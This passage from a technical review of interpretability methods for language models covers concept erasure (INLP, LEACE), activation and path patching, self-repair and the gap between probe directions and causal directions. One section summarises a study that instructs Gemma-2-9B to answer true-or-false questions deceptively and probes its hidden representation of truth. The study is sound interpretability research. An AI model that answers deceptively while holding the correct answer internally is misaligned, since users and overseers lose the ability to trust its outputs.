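where μ is the mean of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The formula subtracts the mean and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The projection Π keeps only the part that correlates with the label. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

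Belrose and colleagues give an example in which each activation is two numbers. The first number, x₁, and the label, z, are each +1 or −1 at random, independently of each other. The second number is x₁ + z. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so mean projection sets the second number to 0, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE sets it to x₁, with an average squared change of 1. Both methods remove all information about z, but LEACE keeps the part of the second number that is unrelated to the label.

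The means of k classes can differ in at most k − 1 independent directions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a probe could still beat the majority baseline afterwards.

### Amnesic probing with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the original study with all three erasers, using the three properties for which the original data were available. For mean projection with many classes, they subtracted the mean of all the other classes from each class's mean, then projected out all the resulting directions at once. With the word visible, BERT's word prediction accuracy was 94.12% before erasure and changed as follows.

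| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| Random directions, as many as INLP | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random directions, as many as mean projection | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random directions, as many as LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

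Removing random directions, the method's own control, did more damage than INLP for dependency labels and fine part of speech, so these two results give no evidence that BERT uses the labels. The same happened with hidden words. The result for fine part of speech contradicts the original study, where accuracy was 56.47% after random removal. INLP removed 585 directions in that study and 765 in the repeat, and the number of rounds it needs depends partly on chance. The published figures come from a single run, though other runs gave similar results.

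Mean projection and LEACE pass the random-direction control for all three properties, because removing 12 to 45 random directions does almost no harm. They also pass the label-restoring control more clearly than INLP does. Restoring the dependency label brought accuracy to 96.75% after mean projection and 96.58% after LEACE, compared with 87.06% after INLP.

Results with the better erasers still show that part of speech matters to word prediction, but the effect appears much smaller. Erasing the coarse tags lowered accuracy by 32 points in the original study and by 21 when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated it with INLP, but by only 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. When the words were masked, LEACE lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 50.44%. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of how much BERT uses a label unless the same eraser is used in every comparison.

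### If performance does not fall

A network may still use a label after linear erasure, because erasure makes the class means equal but can leave nonlinear information about the label. Suppose an activation is a single number, equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the label is 1 when the number is ±2 and 0 when it is ±1. Both classes have a mean of 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than chance. A later layer can still recover the label perfectly by computing the number's distance from zero.

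In real activations, information can survive linear erasure in a form that nonlinear classifiers can read. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) describes a method for erasing nonlinear information. It works against classifiers of the same mathematical form as the one used for erasure, but other nonlinear classifiers can still recover the label. The network's later layers are also nonlinear and may not share that form, so they may still be able to use the information.

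A label can also remain linearly decodable within part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender might be unpredictable across a whole set of biographies but predictable among the nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equalising the means across the whole dataset, as LEACE does, is different from equalising them within each class of the main task. If a network uses gender only for some professions, an eraser fitted to all of them may leave the gender information that the network uses.

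Redundant copies of the information can also cause a false negative. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, consider an activation with two identical copies of a sentence's structure. If the later layers use the first copy and the probe learns the second, an edit guided by the probe changes only the unused copy. The output then stays the same even though the network uses sentence structure.

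Researchers estimated how much information BERT's vectors hold about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half of each vector held 2.2 nats (a unit of information similar to the bit), the second half 2.6 and the whole vector 2.7, so the two halves held largely the same information. The researchers then trained probes with random parts of the input switched off, which forces a probe to learn from every copy of the information. Editing the vectors with these probes changed the answers of a question-answering version of BERT much more than editing them with ordinary probes. An earlier study had found no sign that this model used sentence structure.

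Linear erasure removes any linear backup copies of the information in the vector it edits. INLP removes them iteratively until none remain, and LEACE removes them all at once. Copies at other tokens survive, and later layers may also compensate for the edit through self-repair.

Erasing a label may also have no effect because the network has already used it in earlier layers. Phrase boundaries seemed unimportant at BERT's last layer, but when Elazar and colleagues erased them from earlier layers in the hidden-word setting, prediction worsened most at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and at layer 6 for phrase ends. A null result at one layer therefore applies only to the computation from that layer onwards.

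Later layers can rebuild a label that was erased early. With the word visible, Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. Those probes scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points below normal. Belrose and colleagues addressed this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to the input of every layer. They fitted each eraser to activations that the previous erasers had already changed. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions at every layer left it at 0.69.

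### If performance does fall

A fall in accuracy after erasure can come from losing information that merely correlates with the erased label. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that when a classifier's task is correlated with the label being erased, a linear probe for the label can rely partly on the task's features, even if the label's own features would give it 100% accuracy. This happens when the task's features help separate the examples closest to the probe's decision boundary.

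Suppose each activation has two coordinates, a gender feature and a profession feature, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the profession feature. Gender and profession are correlated in the training data, so the gender probe learns the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Two people with the same profession feature have activations (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5). Projecting out the probe's direction moves them to (0.12, −0.16) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their profession features now have opposite signs, so the classifier, which ignored gender before the projection, gives them different predictions because their gender features differed.

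Kumar and colleagues tested for this by erasing information that they had trained classifiers not to use. One classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the information erased was whether the second sentence contained a negation word such as "never". The training examples either all contained negation or all lacked it, so the classifier could not learn to rely on it. They then erased negation with INLP, using data in which negation and contradiction were correlated, and the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data, its accuracy did not fall to chance.

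The random-direction control does not detect this error, because random directions rarely contain much of the correlated feature. Restoring the label is a better check, since knowing whether a sentence contains "never" does not fully reveal whether it contradicts another sentence. This check becomes weaker as the correlation grows, because the label then reveals more about the answer. Mean projection and LEACE have the same problem. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, the average activations for men and women also differ in their profession feature, and both methods remove part of that feature.

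Performance can also fall because the edit damages activations in ways that have little to do with the label. Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with a simpler eraser that gives the same linear guarantee but ignores correlations between dimensions. Scrubbing LLaMA 7B with the simpler eraser raised its loss to 3.24 bits per byte, compared with 1.73 for LEACE, so the extra loss must come from the edit. LEACE also did considerable damage in some models. It raised the loss of Pythia 12B to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 scored by a baseline that ignores context and uses only each token's frequency. Missing part-of-speech information alone can't easily explain a loss that high.

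### Merging groups or moving between them

Erasure and patching ask different questions of the same activation. An eraser tries to remove the distinction between groups of the label partition, so that a singular subject and a plural subject look alike. A patch can instead move an activation from the singular group to the plural group. *MidSteer* (2026) expresses a similar contrast for linear edits in terms of the covariance between activations and label. If r is the edit, A the activation and Z the label, then

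erasure: Cov(r(A), Z) = 0

switching: Cov(r(A), Z) = −Cov(A, Z)

An ideal eraser would map a singular activation a and a plural activation a′ to the same point. If the network originally gave different outputs for a and a′ in some context, at least one of those outputs would change, because the merged activation can produce only one output in that context. Real erasers do not merge activations this completely. LEACE gives the two groups the same mean but usually leaves individual activations distinct, so the network may still respond to them differently. Amnesic probing also tests each edited activation only in the run it came from, whereas the causal partition depends on the activation's effects in all contexts.

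The network may also never reach the merged point in an ordinary run. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out that English has a plural version of "the boy with the keys", which is "the boys with the keys", but no version in which the subject has no grammatical number. An activation with its number switched therefore corresponds to a natural sentence, but one with its number erased does not.

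They compared the two kinds of edit on BERT, which had to choose between verb forms such as "locks" and "lock". Separate probes measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how completely each edit had changed the subject's grammatical number and how far it had left another noun's number unchanged. The results at the last layer were as follows.

| Edit | Intended change to the subject's number | Other noun's number left alone |
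|---|---|---|
| INLP (erases number) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep (switches number) | 1.00 | 0.72 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each activation to the other side of their boundaries. Canby and colleagues suggest that INLP's low score may be partly due to the probes used to check it, which were not trained on activations without number information and might not give singular and plural equal probability. The effect on BERT's answers does not depend on those probes. Before any edit, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.62% of the time, and at most of the strengths tested, AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time. Random damage would be unlikely to reverse the answers so consistently, so this is better evidence that BERT uses the subject's number than a drop towards chance would be.

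AlterRep still uses a probe's directions to compute the new activation, so it can also change features correlated with grammatical number. Patching in an activation from "the boys with the keys" requires no probe and uses an activation that BERT produced for a real sentence. But the patch also carries over everything else at that site that differs between the two sentences.

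## How do the residual stream and other token positions separate prediction from effect?

As the unread copy showed, an activation can predict an output that it does not affect, because the same input also determines the context.

In the causal graph, the input affects the site's activation and the context, and both of these affect the output. In an ordinary run, the activation predicts the output partly because it influences it and partly because it carries information about the input, and therefore about the context. A patch cuts the arrow from the input to the site, so only the activation's own influence remains. Comparing ordinary runs on the same input, as a medical researcher might compare patients who share a common cause, can't isolate this influence because the activation at the site is the same in every run.

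McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that researchers who study networks know the causal graph completely, down to individual parameters, and can set any value in it. These researchers can therefore trace each route that bypasses a site.

### Routes around a site

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how information moves through GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A typical prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model scored the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time. This task illustrates three kinds of bypass path.

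The first bypass is the residual stream, which carries the outputs of earlier layers past each head. The other heads in the same layer also add their outputs to it. Patching one head's output therefore changes one term in a sum and leaves the other terms at their values from the destination prompt. Every head and MLP in a transformer has such a bypass, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

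Copies at other positions give the information another route to the output. "John" occurs twice in the example, so patching the first occurrence leaves the second in place. Attention can also copy information from one token to later ones.

In the third route, four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) attend mainly from the last token to the second "John". They copy information about it to the last position, where it steers later heads away from that name. A patch at the second "John" can change what these heads copy if it is made before layer 7. After layer 8 it no longer can, although a probe could probably still identify the name from the activation there.

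### From a whole layer to a single direction

None of these routes exists if the site is the residual stream after one layer at every position, because no context remains. The final output is then a function of the site alone: Y = g(A). For any activation a that occurs in an ordinary run,

P(Y = y | A = a) = [g(a) = y] = P(Y = y | do(A = a))

Both probabilities are 1 for the answer g(a) and 0 for every other answer. The observational and causal partitions are therefore the same for activations that occur in ordinary runs. We can't observe an activation that never occurs in an ordinary run, but patching it in would still produce an output.

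The agreement between the two groupings applies only to predictions of the network's own output, so a probe for an outside label, such as the prompt's language, can still separate activations that have the same effect.

When the site is a single position, the streams at all the other positions become context. They come from the same text, so the activation at the site helps to predict what they contain, and some of them may hold information copied from it. How much this matters depends on the layer. After the last layer, a language model computes the next token from the last position only, so the stream there has no bypass and its two partitions coincide. At every other position, a patch after the last layer cannot change the next token, even if a probe can predict that token perfectly from the activation.

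If the site is one head's output at one position, the context also includes the residual stream at that position and the outputs of the other heads in the layer. The head computes its output from streams that also bypass it. Its output may therefore predict the answer because of information already in those streams, whether or not that output affects the answer.

When an intervention changes only a subspace, the rest of the vector also becomes part of the context. It may hold another copy of the same information, as Tucker and colleagues found in the two halves of BERT's vectors. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, pushing the residual stream along a probe's direction did not change the models' behaviour at any strength tested, but replacing the whole hidden state did change it at certain layers. The probe may have found a direction that only correlates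 with the information the model uses.

### Counting objects with a vision transformer

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and activation patching throughout a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square tiles and computes a vector for each one. An extra token, called CLS for "classification", gathers information from the whole image.

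The model was ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. It was trained first on photographs, then to count between 1 and 10 objects in synthetic images. The objects were black squares of one tile and black rectangles of three tiles, aligned so that every tile was either fully black or empty. There were 100 images for each count, three quarters for training and one quarter for testing, and the model reached 100% accuracy on both sets.

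In their main example, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and the other contained only the square. They patched activations between the two images one layer at a time and measured the difference between the model's scores for "2" and "1".

| Activation moved | From | Into | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Two-object image | One-object image | Early |
| Empty tiles in the rectangle's place | One-object image | Two-object image | Early |
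| Square | Two-object image | One-object image | Middle |
| Square | One-object image | Two-object image | Middle |
| CLS token | Two-object image | One-object image | Last |
| CLS token | One-object image | Two-object image | Last |

We would expect the first two results if early layers mostly describe individual tiles, because the patch then in effect adds or removes an object. It is more surprising that patching the square in the middle layers switched the model's answer to the count in the source image. Both images contain the square, so this patch does not add or remove an object, and the square's activation must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

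Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to predict the count from the CLS token, from a randomly chosen object token and from a randomly chosen background token. All three did poorly in the early layers. Accuracy on the CLS token rose above 90% in the middle layers, where patching that token did not yet change the answer. Accuracy on object tokens rose more slowly and passed 90% only in the last layers, where patching those tokens no longer changed the answer.

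The model counts perfectly, so its answer always equals the true count. The accurate probes on late object tokens therefore also predict the model's output, and the choice of label can't explain the mismatch with patching. Many observational groups fall within one causal group, as with the unread copy in the small network described earlier.

Part of this result may follow from the network's design. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) note in *The Explainability Illusion* that most vision transformers trained as classifiers compute the class from the last layer's CLS token alone. If the counting model does the same, object tokens after the last layer cannot affect its answer. In one pair of images, Huang and Chang patched a rectangle from an image with four objects into an image with only the rectangle. Patching at layers 6 to 8 raised the answer from 1 to 2, but patching at layers 9 to 11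 left it at 1. Layer 11 is the last, so the design alone does not explain the results at layers 9 and 10, where attention could still move information out of the object tokens.

The opposite mismatch, in which middle-layer object tokens affect the answer but are hard to decode, is less clear. The probe had to predict the exact count from one random object token, while a patch only needs a difference between two particular activations. A token that encodes the count roughly could therefore change the answer when patched, even if a probe can't decode the exact count from it. The other image pairs fit this explanation. Moving the rectangle's activations from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. In the four-object pair, moving the activations for the rectangle and one square raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7, and adding those for a second square never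 raised it to 4. The probes also had only about 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers, so they may have missed information that was there.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding count information from the object tokens to the CLS token during the middle layers. A patch on the CLS token would leave the object tokens unchanged, so they could supply the original count again. Huang and Chang call this explanation preliminary. They found the same general patterns across the 20 image pairs they tested, but all the experiments used one trained model and very simple images.

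In other vision transformers, a model's accuracy determines little about what its tile tokens predict. Schaffer and colleagues applied each model's own classifier to individual tile tokens from photographs and counted the images in which tiles on the object scored higher for the correct class than tiles in the background. This was true of 98.4% of images for one version of ViT-B/16, but only 6.4% for a version trained with a different optimisation method and 1.4% for DeiT-S/16. Almost all the models they compared classified whole images with over 88% accuracy. They also proved that, for a simple task, one transformer design can implement the best possible classifier with either pattern.

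### Path patching

Testing Huang and Chang's explanation would require changing what the CLS token receives from the object tokens while leaving the other routes unchanged. Path patching does this by giving a replacement value to some of the computations that use an activation, while the others still receive the original. Wang and colleagues introduced it for attention heads, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths.

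They explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, whose outputs are both added to a residual stream:

Y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each appearance its own name makes it possible to change one path at a time:

Y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

An ordinary patch on f₀'s output changes both x₁ and x₃. A researcher can change only what f₁ receives from f₀ by changing x₃ and leaving everything else unchanged.

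The results below are for f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(u) = −u/2, with an original input of 1 and a replacement of 0.

| Path changed | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | |
| f₀ straight to the output (x₁) | −0.5 | −2 |
| f₀ through f₁ (x₃) | 2.5 | +1 |
| Both, as in an ordinary patch | 0.5 | −1 |

The ordinary patch measures the total effect, −1. The direct effect is −2, and the later layer offsets half of it. The two path effects add up exactly to the total here because f₁ is linear, but they may not in a transformer.

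For a component that writes to the last position of a language model, McGrath and colleagues give the direct effect on the score of token i as

direct effect = [(ã − a) G W / σ]ᵢ

where a is the component's original output, ã is its replacement, W converts the final stream into a score for each token, and G and σ come from the final normalisation, which rescales the stream. This formula holds σ and every other component's output fixed. Components at earlier positions have no direct effect on the next token, since only attention can carry their information to the last position.

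Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They took replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. Patching only the direct path from each head to the output pointed to three "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, and two heads that lower the correct name's score. They then patched the paths into the name movers' queries, which control where those heads attend, and found the four heads in layers 7 and 8 that copy information about the second "John". An ordinary patch could have shown that these four heads affect the output, but not that they do so by changing where the name movers attend.

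The final account covers 26 heads. With every other head replaced by its own average output, GPT-2 small kept 87% of its usual score difference between the two names.

Path patching can also show that an explanation leaves out important paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. In a two-layer model, the paths in the simplest version of the explanation accounted for 28.2% of these heads' measured effect on prediction loss. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, leaving about half unexplained.

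### Self-repair after a component is removed

In the two-layer example, removing f₀ reduces the output by less than f₀'s direct effect, because f₁ responds to the change. Researchers call it self-repair when a later component makes up for a removed one. Wang and colleagues saw this when they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages. The score difference between the two names fell by only 5%, and eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, contributed to it instead. Someone looking only at the output might have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

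McGrath and colleagues found the same in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output at a time with outputs from 15 other prompts and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In their main examples, one later attention layer then raised the score of the model's top answer by more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

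Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, which trains a model to work with parts missing. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so self-repair does not require dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the tests to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. They measured self-repair as

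self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but its size varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

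Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation and needs no backup component. The normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so normalisation amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this amplification offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as approximate.

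Self-repair affects the causal partition because the partition depends on total effects. If repair were complete, a name mover head's usual activation and one that promoted no name would lead to the same output, so they would belong to the same causal group even though the model uses the head's output in ordinary runs.

### The same head in two contexts

The apparent importance of a head also depends on which prompt provides the context. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this for GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, x was a sentence like the one about Mary and John, and x′ was a version with three unrelated names. Let Y(x) be the score difference between the two names in an ordinary run on x, and let Y(x, M(x′)) be the difference when head M's output comes from x′. They compared the loss from removing the head's usual output with the gain from adding it to the other prompt:

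interaction = [Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))] − [Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)]

For one name mover, the loss was 0.294 and the gain was 2.575, so the interaction was −2.281. The head ranked twelfth of 144 by loss and first by gain. In the ordinary sentence, other routes largely made up for its absence, but in the sentence with unrelated names, those routes had much less useful information to carry. The causal partition averages over contexts, so an experiment in only one direction may estimate it poorly.

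The interaction is zero if the patch or the change of context makes no difference to the stream, or if their effects add up. It also tends to be small when the prompts are similar. The rankings of all heads by loss and by gain had a correlation of 0.919 when x′ only swapped the two names, compared with 0.509 when x′ used unrelated names.

### Finding the backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measuring one component at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because removing either one changes nothing. They instead remove the main heads first and then test how much more each remaining head matters.

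On the Mary-and-John task, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing the three name movers lowered the score difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also held the backups' outputs at their original values, the score difference fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups had hidden part of the name movers' effect. The method was less precise on other groups of heads. Its ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.123.

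Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads most similar to name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. The effect of another backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they were absent.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair needs no component that switches on after damage. They studied four language models that judged statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they changed it in steps and measured the contribution of later components. Their model of the response is a straight line:

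E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the later component's contribution to the correct verdict, and "own" is the part of E that does not depend on the signal. The signal has its usual value at λ = 1 and the value for the opposite verdict at λ = −1. If γ is negative, the component's contribution rises as the signal weakens.

Of the 81 later components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted responses at intermediate strengths left out of the fit. The researchers conclude that the opposition is already present in the intact model and that removing the signal releases it, much as removing f₀ releases the opposition from f₁ in the two-layer example. However, they studied one task at one token position and selected components whose weights favoured or opposed words related to truth.

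This may not explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides self-repair in GPT-2 XL into parts. When ten heads were removed, a response related to the Hydra effect supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair. When at least twenty were removed, that response was at least twice as large as the part from released opposition.

Not every removed component has a replacement. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that a model used to distinguish living things from objects, then searched for backups. The search found no strong, compact replacement, although it could have missed a more widely distributed one. Rushing and Nanda also saw little sign of self-repair for induction heads. When a patch has no effect, self-repair is therefore a possible explanation to test, for example by holding the suspected backups at their original outputs and repeating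 the patch.

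## How often do probe directions match the directions that drive current language models?

Even at a site with no bypass path, a probe's direction can be a poor guide to what the network uses. Researchers often push activations along the direction defined by a linear probe's weights, or remove that direction from the activations, to test whether the network uses the label. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explained why such a test can mislead. A weight vector is a filter for reading a signal out of several measurements. It can differ from the signal's pattern, which is the direction in which the measurements move when the signal changes.

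### Filters and patterns

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, where s is the signal that a probe should predict and n is noise independent of it:

a = (s + n, n)

The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are w = (1, −1) and w · a = s. The second coordinate alone carries no information about s, but its weight is large because subtracting it cancels the noise. When s rises by 1, the activation moves by (1, 0), so the pattern is p = (1, 0).

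Now let the rest of the network compute the output as r · a, with fixed weights r. Whether the output uses s depends on r · p, while adding w to the activation changes the output by r · w. These can disagree in either direction:

| Output weights r | Output | Change from raising s by 1 | Change from adding w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | n | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | s + 2n | +1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | s | +1 | +2 |

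In the first row, the output doesn't depend on s, but adding the probe's weights changes it by lowering the second coordinate. In the second row, the output does depend on s, but adding the weights has no effect because the changes to the two coordinates cancel. Projecting out w can also mislead. It turns the activation into (n + s/2, n + s/2), which makes the output in the first row depend on s.

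Haufe and colleagues showed that multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the measurements gives the pattern's direction, though not necessarily its length. If s and n both have variance 1, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its product with w is (1, 0). The difference between class means gives the same direction. If s is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and n averages 0 in both, the means differ by (2, 0).

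Pushing along the pattern is therefore a better test of whether the network uses s, but it is still imperfect. A pattern estimated from data includes whatever else correlates with the label, like profession in the earlier gender example.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the information a probe can decode with the information a model uses. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, on subjects such as cities and inventors, and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A probe on the layer-20 activation at the last prompt token predicted whether each statement was true, scoring 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model's answers matched the facts only 40% of the time, so whether a statement was true was a poor guide to the model's output.

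The comparison relied on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for most features on any one input. The list in this study had 16,384 features.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by |w · dᵢ|, their alignment with the probe's direction, and then by how much a small change in fᵢ would change the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority. The rank correlation was only 0.10.

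They then removed groups of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation, and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Features near the top of the probe's ranking alone flipped 6%, and random features 1%. A further comparison removed 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative change in the probe's score |
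|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Highest in alignment with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest in the model's sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

The first row uses the features that contribute most to the probe's score on real inputs, which depends partly on how active they are. This measure includes information about the activations that the weights lack, as the covariance matrix did in the two-coordinate example. Choosing features this way nearly tripled the number of flips compared with choosing them by alignment alone. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference between the second and third rows, because the most aligned features removed 13.9% of the activation's length and the shared ones only 5.7%.

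Projecting out the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the output. This may be partly because the researchers fitted the probe by regressing the activations on the truth labels, which estimates something closer to a pattern than a filter. They also tried an ordinary logistic probe. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% however strongly they penalised large weights, but its 30 most important features changed a great deal. The lists for the strongest penalty and for no penalty had an overlap of 0.07, where 1 means identical. When such different weight vectors predict the label about equally well, researchers can't use accuracy to identify the direction the model uses.

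Removing 16 shared features flipped the model's answers on 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model more honest. On held-out statements, the gap between shared features (12.2%) and probe-only features (8.5%) was narrower. The main results come from one model, one layer and one task.

### Probe directions and the training loss

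Wang and colleagues offer a broader comparison. Besides measuring selectivity in the two Pythia models, they asked whether the next-token loss was especially sensitive to changes along each probe's directions. For a probe with k directions in a d-dimensional activation, they computed π, the share of the loss gradient's squared length that falls within those directions. A random set of k directions would capture k/d on average, so their score is

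engagement = log₂ [π / (k/d)]

Probes trained on real labels had higher engagement than probes trained on random word labels in 90% of measurements on Pythia-1B from training step 64 onwards, compared with 59% in the first 32 steps. Directions that predict a real label therefore usually matter more to the loss than directions that predict an arbitrary one.

A positive score shows a weaker match than a successful intervention does. The score can be positive when the probe's directions capture only a small share of the gradient, and the gradient describes only the effects of very small changes. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the features with the largest gradients flipped few answers. Wang and colleagues found that the score for part of speech peaked early in training and then declined, although the label remained easy to decode.

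### Syntax probes and grammar tests

If probes find the syntax that models rely on, we might expect models with higher probe scores to do better on tests of grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their main probe learns a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j in the grammatical tree

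where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' activations. The probe's score is the share of the tree's links that these estimated distances recover. Two other probes used a more constrained matrix and a different task, picking out the word that each word depends on.

The grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Across the 32 models, a probe score 10 points higher went with a BLiMP score only 1.3 points higher, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117, adjusted R² = 0.049). The other two probes predicted BLiMP scores no better.

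Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, agreement between words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to, gave a significant result. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about this result because a control probe, which predicts similarities between word meanings, also predicted the scores for one phenomenon, irregular word forms.

Another comparison used individual sentences from four difficult test sets. The probe succeeded on a sentence if it found the link that mattered, such as the one between a subject and its verb. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases, around the 50% rate at which two unrelated coin tosses would match.

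These results are evidence against using probe scores to predict grammatical ability, but they are little evidence of whether any model uses the probe's directions, because the probes predict an outside label (a parse of the sentence) and the study includes no interventions. The study also covers only 32 models, too few to establish a correlation below about 0.35, and its adjusted R² of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28.

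### Correct inside, wrong in the answer

A probe can also find the correct answer when the model gives the wrong one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained linear probes on questions that agree with common sense, then applied them to 80 questions about cause and effect whose prompts contradict it, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes found the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time.

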